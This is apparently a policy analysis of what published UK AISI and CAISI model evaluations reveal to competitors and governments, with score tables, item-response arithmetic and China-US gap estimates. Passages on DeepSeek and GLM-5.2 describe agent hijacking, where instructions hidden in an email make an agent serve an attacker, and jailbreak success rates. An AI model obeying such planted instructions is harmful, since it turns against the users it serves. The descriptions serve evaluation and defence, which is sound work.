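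UK AISI's small choices about what to publish affected Epoch AI's index. UK AISI had not released a table of scores for many of its tests, so Epoch AI read the scores off the charts, which worked well enough for an index of this kind. But for the newer Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, UK AISI gave only the number of completed attempts and not the average number of steps, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out.

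The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. To judge how well Mythos Preview finds new weaknesses, Epoch AI relied on evidence from the model's users. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This could reflect a better model or more searching, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear, and the government reports did not contain the evidence to settle it.

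### What the reports leave out

The reports on Mythos Preview and the Astra models do not disclose the models' training data, architecture (the internal design of the network) or training methods. The institutes measure what a model does, which does not require knowing how the developer built it. Anyone can learn an open-weight model's architecture by downloading it, but the developer has disclosed that information, not the government.

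A competitor who read the December report could see that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for less than half of what GPT-6 Astra cost, but not why. OpenAI might have trained the newer model to waste fewer steps, made it cheaper to run, or changed its price per token. The competitor could check OpenAI's price list for a price change, but it would have to rely on its own research to investigate the other two explanations.

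## What do comparisons with reference models reveal about other companies?

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming test. Outsiders have never seen the tasks, so that score means very little without the others CAISI published: 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, a low-cost OpenAI model. The report on a Chinese company therefore also included results for two American companies, on a test that neither could run on the other's models.

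### Why testers need them

Reference models also help testers judge risk. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded Sonnet with GPT-4o and the older Sonnet, partly because both had been on the market for months. If a new model does about as well on a hacking test as one that many people already use, its release probably adds little danger, whatever the score. If it does much better, experience with the older models is a poor guide to its risk.

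For this purpose the comparison matters more than the score, so an institute could in principle publish only the comparison. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) comes close to doing this. Its headline finding places two Chinese models level with closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier without giving a score, although the post plots success rates further down.

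CAISI also uses a reference model to compare prices. For the V4 Pro report, it removed every US model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Competitors could infer that OpenAI had no close American rival in that range of price and ability, at least among the models CAISI considered. CAISI also published GPT-5.4 mini's average cost per task in seven benchmarks. Because OpenAI's token prices are public, a reader could estimate roughly how many tokens the model uses per task, though any paying customer could measure that on a public test.

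### Profiles of models that were not the subject

The two joint reports that US AISI and UK AISI published in 2024 each included results for a rival company's models. The November report on Anthropic's Sonnet showed how OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o did on the same biology questions, and that access to a programming environment significantly improved o1-preview's answers about DNA and protein sequences. The December report on OpenAI's o1 showed that Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet had solved a practitioner-level hacking task, "trading game", that o1 had not.

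In its cyber evaluation of Mythos Preview, UK AISI also plotted how far several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, got through The Last Ones. The next best model after Mythos Preview averaged 16 steps, so readers know that GPT-5.4 averaged no more than 16.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models disclose more, because readers can combine them. The table below combines the American models' scores from its reports on V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July. GPT-5.5 has the same scores in both reports, apart from rounding. The table omits three mathematics tests on which every American model scored at least 90%.

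| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 46% | 48% | 66% |
| ExploitBench | 41% | – | – | 38% | 57% |
| PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 61% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | – | 63% | – | – |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 80% | 83% |
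| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| CAISI's overall ability score | 1260 | 749 | 999 | – | – |

A competitor can now use the two reports to compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8, although neither was written for that purpose. The newer model scored eight points higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, but only about one point higher on PortBench, which is private. A reader at OpenAI might suspect that Anthropic's progress in programming was narrower than it appeared from the public benchmark. The evidence is weak, because the PortBench score for Opus 4.8 has a standard error of four points and the test could have missed a real improvement. The benchmarks also test different tasks, since PortBench involves porting programs and SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing reported bugs.

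On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test findings. Three weeks later, the assessment of GLM-5.2 came out with the July table, which gave scores for three American models, including one that was not generally available.

There is little evidence on whether companies agree to have their models used as references. In 2024 the institutes gave the developer of each tested model their initial findings before the model's release, but there is no known record of them showing drafts to the companies whose models were used for comparison. They may not have needed special permission to use commercial models. In the o1 tests, they accessed the upgraded Sonnet through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, and the other reference models through their developers' public interfaces.

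Testing with safeguards disabled is different because it requires the developer's cooperation. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply the government with models that have limited or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. A company that agrees to such tests has not necessarily agreed to appear in a published table about another company's product, though it may have agreed to that privately.

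### How CAISI's scale works

The overall ability scores in the table come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. For the V4 Pro report, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to each of five subject areas.

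The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then come to e^(θ − δ). For two models A and B attempting the same task, the ratio of their odds is

e^(θ_A − δ) / e^(θ_B − δ) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The task's difficulty cancels out, so if the assumption holds, the gap between two models is the same on every task. This makes the published figure useful to a reader with different tasks.

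CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as in the Elo system for rating chess players. A lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400). The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by 10^1.15, or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

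The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between the American companies' models. GPT-5.5 was 261 points ahead of Opus 4.6, an older model, so its odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times as high. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 82% of the time.

CAISI gives both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the two scores is between 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's expected success rate on the example task is between 92% and 95%. These narrow ranges cover only statistical error and depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability.

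### Using a reference model as a bridge

A laboratory without access to GPT-5.5 can still estimate how the model would score on the laboratory's own private test. It can download V4 Pro, run it on the test many times and record how often it solves each task. It can then use each success rate and V4 Pro's published ability to work out how hard that task is on CAISI's scale. Finally, it can use these difficulties and GPT-5.5's published ability to calculate GPT-5.5's probability of solving each task. The average of those probabilities is GPT-5.5's estimated score.

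The laboratory has to do this task by task, because applying the 14-fold odds directly to V4 Pro's average score gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. For example, V4 Pro would average 50% on a test if it solved half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 would then solve the easy tasks about 99% of the time, only 9 points more than V4 Pro, and the hard tasks about 61% of the time. Its average would be 80%, not the 93% obtained by applying the odds to V4 Pro's average.

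CAISI's results show how large this error can be. Given V4 Pro's 44% on PortBench, the shortcut predicts 92% for GPT-5.5, which scored 78%. It also predicts 92% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and 98% on SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 81%. Differences in difficulty between tasks probably explain some of these gaps, but the assumption of a single ability may also be wrong.

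Open-weight models make especially good reference models. UK AISI notes that they give users a stable base, since the provider cannot alter or withdraw a downloaded copy. CAISI also describes its set-up in enough detail for a reader to imitate much of it, including the version of GLM-5.2 it ran, the agent software and the token limits. A careful reader would first try to reproduce some of CAISI's scores on public tests, much as CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in its own configuration. A report on a Chinese open-weight model therefore gives readers a model they can keep and compare others against, along with its results relative to American models they may not be able to use.

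CAISI uses the same logic when its data are incomplete. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used item response theory to estimate the rest of the score. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI estimated overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and their estimate had a wider confidence interval than those for other models. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks uses a broadly similar approach. No rival company or foreign government is publicly known to have used CAISI's scores this way, but doing so would take only modest computing and statistics.

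### When the bridge fails

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare results from two different papers. They usually solve it with test equating, which uses something the papers share, such as a set of common questions, to convert marks on one paper into marks on the other. The conversion is reliable only if both papers measure the same ability, candidates sit them under similar conditions, and the same conversion works for different groups of candidates. Comparisons between language models often meet none of these conditions.

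ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, both hacking tests in the table above, measure different skills. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on the first and was five points behind on the second, though that smaller gap could be chance. A rival that used GPT-5.5 as its bridge would conclude from the first test that Mythos Preview was far stronger, and from the second that the two models were about equal. To choose between these conclusions, it would have to know which test its own tasks resembled more.

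V4 Pro shows the same problem on a larger scale. On short hacking tasks, UK AISI found it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, a range that requires a long chain of actions, it did worse than Anthropic's weaker Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled on the range because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. Either way, the gap between two models on short tasks is a poor guide to the gap on long ones.

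Even within one benchmark, models can disagree about which tasks are hard. In the December 2024 results for Cybench, the two versions of Sonnet together solved the challenge "Flag Command" in 18 of 20 attempts and "skilift" in 13 of 20. o1-preview solved "Flag Command" in only 4 of 10 attempts and "skilift" in all 10. CAISI's formula gives each task one difficulty for all models, so it cannot represent such a reversal. Averaging over many tasks partly evens out these differences, so the bridge works better on a large and varied private test than on a small one.

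The software around a model can also change the distance. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A reader who ran GLM-5.2 with an ordinary prompt would think the tasks were harder than they are, and so underestimate every other model placed using GLM-5.2. Safeguards can cause the same error if a customer uses GPT-5.5 as the bridge, because the public version may refuse hacking tasks that CAISI's version attempted.

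Budgets matter most when models differ in how well they use extra time. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. A reader who ran only a short test could find the two models equal. A mid-2026 post listed on UK AISI's *Blog* reported that raising limits on computing changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast the frontier appears to move. But on its short hacking tasks, UK AISI still matched the two Chinese models with the same closed-weight models after it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a larger set of tasks.

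The last difficulty is that a model's published score can change between reports. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. Six days after NIST released that assessment, the Kimi K3 report listed the same model at 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The July standard error was 0.9 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance and may come from a change in the set-up. CAISI also refits its ability scale for each report. For GLM-5.2 it used 15 benchmarks instead of 16, and it fitted a separate scale for cyber. Before subtracting a score on one of these scales from a score on another, a reader needs to check that models common to both are the same distance apart on each.

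Together, these problems make the bridge better for placing models roughly than for comparing models with close scores. A gap of 460 points would probably remain despite most of these problems, but a gap of 50 points, such as the one between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, might easily reverse on a private test.

### When a relative result discloses less

Comparing a model with a reference model can reveal more to rivals than publishing its score on a secret test. An institute might withhold the score and write only that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.5. A rival with access to GPT-5.5 could then test that model on any task and get a good idea of the new model's abilities. It could have learned almost nothing from the score alone, because it had never seen the test.

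On a public test, however, a rival learns more from an exact score than from a phrase like "about as well as", because it can run its own model on the same tasks and see where it stands. The coarser the comparison, the less the rival learns. UK AISI's range of four to seven months, for example, runs from Opus 4.6 back to Opus 4.5, and a reader would need the charts to place GLM-5.2 more exactly. An institute could protect a model's profile by publishing the range without the charts, but outsiders would then be unable to check how it had arrived at the range.

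A comparison also reveals less about the tested model if readers cannot use the reference model. Most companies could not run Mythos Preview on their own tests in July 2026, so it would have been little help to them in judging Z.ai's model. But its scores were themselves new information, so a report about Z.ai also revealed something about Anthropic. GPT-4o was nearly the opposite case in November 2024. It had been on sale for months, so OpenAI's rivals learned little from its scores on public tests that they could not have measured themselves. For the same reason, they could use it to work out how good Anthropic's new model was. An institute that names its reference models therefore has to choose, to some extent, which company's information to reveal.

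## What do evaluations of Chinese models tell their developers and both governments?

Most of the Chinese models that CAISI has evaluated are free to download, so their developers can run the public tests themselves. CAISI's reports add scores from its private tests and the US government's estimate of how far behind the models are, and they explain how the government reached that estimate.

### The findings

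CAISI published its first evaluation, of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, in September 2025. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were private and had been built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every test of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

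DeepSeek's models did much worse on security than leading American models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the American models. With a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. For the same results, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

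In December 2025 CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores are more mixed, as the two models tied at 40% on Cybench but Kimi led by 14 points on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%. When CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

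CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro contradicted DeepSeek's own results. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on three mathematics tests and 90% on graduate-level science questions, but the American models also scored 87% or more, so those tests could hardly show a gap. V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, such as abstract reasoning, where it scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

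In July, GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. It also held out longer than other Chinese models against attacks tailored to it by an automated system, though not as long as the American ones. Its refusals were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve the same kind of work without the stated bad intent.

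UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release on 16 July. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. One of these, ExploitBench, gives credit for each stage of an attack on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code, on none of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models, which the institutes did not name, reached it on an average of 20.

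On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

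### Eight months, or four to seven?

CAISI estimated in May that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. In July UK AISI estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber. The table shows which models each institute matched.

| Source | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Closest earlier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
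| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| UK AISI, July | V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

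The estimates conflict less than they appear to. CAISI's eight-month estimate covers DeepSeek's April model across five subjects, while UK AISI tested only cyber ability and included Z.ai's stronger June model. Both institutes measured GLM-5.2's cyber ability and found it comparable to the same Anthropic model, although they used different tests.

Results also depended on the type of task. Both Chinese models did better on UK AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, than on the cyber range The Last Ones. V4 Pro's result on the range falls outside the headline estimate because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old and had not been among the leading cyber models. UK AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

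The institutes also calculate the gap differently. UK AISI looks for the earlier closed-weight model with the most similar results, while CAISI fits a straight line through the item response scores of each country's successive leading models. Leading models come out months apart, so under UK AISI's method a small change in score can change the match and add several months to the gap or remove them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read UK AISI's chart slightly differently from the institute in *Import AI 465*, placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its gap five to eight months.

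A gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. If a Chinese model has ability θ at time t, and the best American model had ability F(t) at that time, the gap L is the number of months for which

F(t − L) = θ

If the American frontier rises steadily by s points a month, this becomes

L = (F(t) − θ) / s

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points on CAISI's scale. Spread over the eight-month gap, that lead implies that the American frontier rose by about 58 points a month, which multiplies the odds of solving a given task by about 1.4 each month. DeepSeek would have to improve at that rate just to stay eight months behind. If the American rate doubled, the same 460 points would amount to four months.

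So a shorter gap in months does not necessarily mean that Chinese models are closer in ability. UK AISI had measured a gap in cyber ability of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap then narrowed while the frontier was advancing quickly, so some of the narrowing may reflect the arithmetic above. UK AISI also warned that its result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

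### Do the tests understate open-weight models?

UK AISI acknowledged that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models’ maximum capability", because it had not tried to optimize their performance. The institute's earlier gains from improving another model's scaffold suggest that this could matter, but it did not estimate how much this affected the gap.

To reduce this problem, CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended for GLM-5.2 and ran the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. But it used the same general-purpose agent for most of its tests, and a developer might get better results from its model with an agent built specifically for that model.

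Comparisons at equal token limits also leave out a large difference in price. On short tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro. At those prices, an attacker could buy about 44 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If V4 Pro had a 5% chance of solving a harder task on each attempt, and attempts were independent and cost the same, it would have about a 90% chance of solving the task at least once in 44 attempts. But harder tasks use more tokens, and extra attempts don't help with a task the model cannot do at all.

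Someone with the weights can also train the model further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that testers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after more training. Three of the contributors work at Z.ai, and the others at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI trained the models further for these comparisons, so their scores are not an upper limit on what the models could do.

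CAISI's May estimate is biased in the other direction as a measure of how far apart the laboratories are. It compared publicly released models, and American companies had stronger unreleased ones. Chinese companies may also have had some. The published gap is therefore more useful for judging when an ability will become widely available than which country's researchers are ahead.

### What the developers could learn

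DeepSeek learned which of its results an outside tester could not reproduce. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. DeepSeek presumably already knew its model's score on the public hacking tests, or could find it out. The 44% score on PortBench was new to DeepSeek, and suggested that the model's programming skill carried over poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

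CAISI similarly corrected Z.ai, which had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had published no results on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's scores were the first official ones in all three areas.

A developer's score can differ from a government's even if the developer did not cheat. CAISI's 2025 report found that developers' own scores were sometimes higher than its own, especially in software engineering. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* lists the researchers' explanations, including different agents, token budgets, tools and versions of the data, as well as chance.

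The most useful finding for Moonshot AI was probably that K3 could not finish an exploit, even though its general scores were close to those of the best American models. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks at the expense of broader ability. The Decoder suggested distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training on Fable's answers would provide few examples of that skill.

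That explanation fits the scores, but so do simpler ones. Moonshot may have put less effort into K3's hacking skills than into its programming skills. Its researchers know how they trained K3 and could tell which explanation is right, while other readers can only guess.

### Did later models improve?

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, did better on two points that CAISI had criticized. It solved 74% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, up from 55% for V3.1, though CAISI may have changed its set-up in between. The cost comparison also reversed, with V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI used a newer American model than in 2025 and compared costs only on tasks that both models had solved.

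Z.ai improved faster, announcing GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai reported that its ExploitBench score had risen from 24.4 to 54.4. It also reported 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was still behind both at turning a flaw into a working attack.

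None of this shows that the reports caused the improvements. Any developer wants a cheaper model that programs better, and four weeks is very little time to plan and train a new one. Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected, which suggests it was not trying to raise a low hacking score.

The 24.4 that Z.ai gave for GLM-5.2 matches the figure in the joint Kimi K3 report, not CAISI's slightly earlier figure of 21.4%. This suggests that Z.ai may have read the government figures and copied the number, but it may also have taken it from another public source or got the same result in its own test.

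Z.ai also strengthened its safeguards by adding systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and by training GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks. It then held back the weights for two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety for such a delay. CAISI had criticized GLM-5.2's safeguards a month earlier, but Z.ai said it delayed the weights because of the new model's abilities.

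### What Beijing and Washington gain

Chinese officials could have their own laboratories run most of the public tests. CAISI also gives them the US government's estimate and the method behind it. They can see that CAISI weights cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, and that its trend lines use only models that set a new national record. An official who expects the next estimate to influence American policy could therefore predict roughly how a new Chinese model would change that estimate.

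The evaluations also show what the US government chose to measure. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The published results therefore do not show how capable CAISI thinks Chinese models are in dangerous biology.

The American government can use the evaluations to check claims made by companies it cannot oversee. After Moonshot presented K3 as comparable to the best American models, Chris McGuire, an analyst quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, responded by citing the joint assessment. The British institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed-weight models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

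Politicians have used the results to argue for restrictions. After the 2025 report, Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped it would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. An article in Just Security proposed turning government measurements into safety standards that buyers and cloud companies would adopt, and predicted that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting them.

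### How Chinese readers responded

UK AISI's post on the cyber gap covered a Z.ai product, and Z.ai staff have since cited it. In their framework, published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues use the post to support the argument that defenders benefit from models they can inspect and run on their own computers. They do not cite it for its estimate of four to seven months.

A government estimate of the gap could still matter under the proposed framework, which recommends light checks for open-weight models well below the closed-weight frontier, standard tests for models level with it, and the most intensive tests for models beyond it. A developer that followed this advice would need to know the gap before each release, and could use the government's estimate.

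Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as planned, four days after the joint assessment. There is no public evidence on whether the assessment affected that decision. In Hong Kong, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-weight models. A low hacking score can thus help a Chinese company by weakening the case for restricting its model.

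Chinese readers also get American estimates in translation. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese version of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put China three to 12 months behind. The introduction warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact and asked them to read it critically. The think tank also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, which would give Chinese developers an official outside assessment of their models.

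There is no known official Chinese reply to CAISI's evaluations. The closest is China's response to a separate American advisory from September 2026, which accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson had not read the specific reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures.

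### How far politics weakens the evidence

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of his department, and the president had ordered the evaluations. Readers in Beijing, or in a third country choosing between suppliers, had good reason to suspect that the conclusion had been decided before the testing.

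Lutnick's description, "trailing far behind", fits the scores on some tests but not on others. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 74% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 90% and V3.1 scored 89%.

The test conditions matter more than the language. For the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' service-level protections switched on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without adding protections, and warned that the developers' own services might give different results. This is a sensible way to find out what someone can do with a downloaded copy, but it doesn't fairly test which company did more to train its model to refuse.

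Later reports include findings that would not help sell American models. CAISI found that V4 Pro was better value for money than other models of similar ability, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than earlier Chinese models. Chinese developers can also repeat the public tests on their own weights, so CAISI would run a high risk of being caught if it invented a score. Outsiders cannot check PortBench this way. The scores therefore deserve more trust than the press statements, and the public-test scores deserve the most.

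### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions also publish results for named American models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models in seven areas of risk, from hacking to self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, with red meaning unacceptable risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported that no model had reached a red zone and that all had stayed in the green zone for cyber attacks.

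The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) covers 13 models, five of them American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers used Cybench and their own expanded test, PACEbench, which has 32 simulated environments. They found that models could quickly solve easy and medium hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. Two months later, UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview showed that this limit no longer held.

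American developers probably learn less from these reports than Chinese developers learn from CAISI's. They already know their own models and have versions without safeguards, which a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to get. They can still learn how their models compare with Chinese ones on PACEbench, and which risks Chinese researchers take seriously. The February edition also covers persuasion, deception and agents that develop unsafe behavior as they accumulate memory and tools, none of which is a main subject of CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

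The Shanghai reports group models by whether they are open or closed, not by country, and Liu and colleagues describe AI safety as a global public good. The reports are therefore less obviously political than the 2025 DeepSeek release, though a state-backed laboratory has its own reasons to present Chinese and American models as having the same risks. Other Chinese bodies are building similar tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for evaluating frontier risks, with contributors from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

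## How much do averages and unnamed models hide?

An institute can publish what it found without naming the models. UK AISI began this way in May 2024, with *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The institute tested five models that major laboratories had already released to the public, and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

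UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report (December 2025) also mostly omits code names. The joint report on Kimi K3 (July 2026) names the Chinese models but gives most of its American results as averages. How much each method hides depends on what the reader already knows.

### Code names

The May 2024 post used the same color name for each model throughout, so a reader could combine a model's results. Green completed less than 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. Green was also slightly weaker than human experts on science questions, and it complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful requests even when no one tried to trick it. Anyone who identified Green from one of these results would also have learned the others.

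A rival could have tried to identify the models by running its own tests. UK AISI had used 83 public hacking problems written for high-school students, 12 written for university students, and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The rival could have run the leading models of spring 2024 on the same problems and compared each model's scores with those shown for each color. It could not have repeated the test of over 600 private chemistry and biology questions, but once it had matched a color to a model, it could have read that model's results off the charts.

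UK AISI gave each developer detailed findings for its own model, so each could probably recognize its own color and rule it out. A reader who knows which five models took part has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible ways to match them to the colors, while a developer that also knows its own color has only 24. No developer has disclosed trying to identify the other models this way.

### Charts of the best score so far

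Most charts in the Trends Report show a step line. At each date, the line gives the highest score of any model released by then:

M(t) = max { s_i : r_i ≤ t }

where s_i is the score of model i and r_i is its release date. UK AISI wrote that it does not label models or companies.

This pooling hides less than an average would, because a maximum is always the score of one particular model. Each upward step in the line shows that model's score and, on the time axis, its release date. Release dates are public, so if only one leading model came out around that date, readers can be fairly sure which model it is. For a model that never set a record, readers learn only that it scored no higher than the line.

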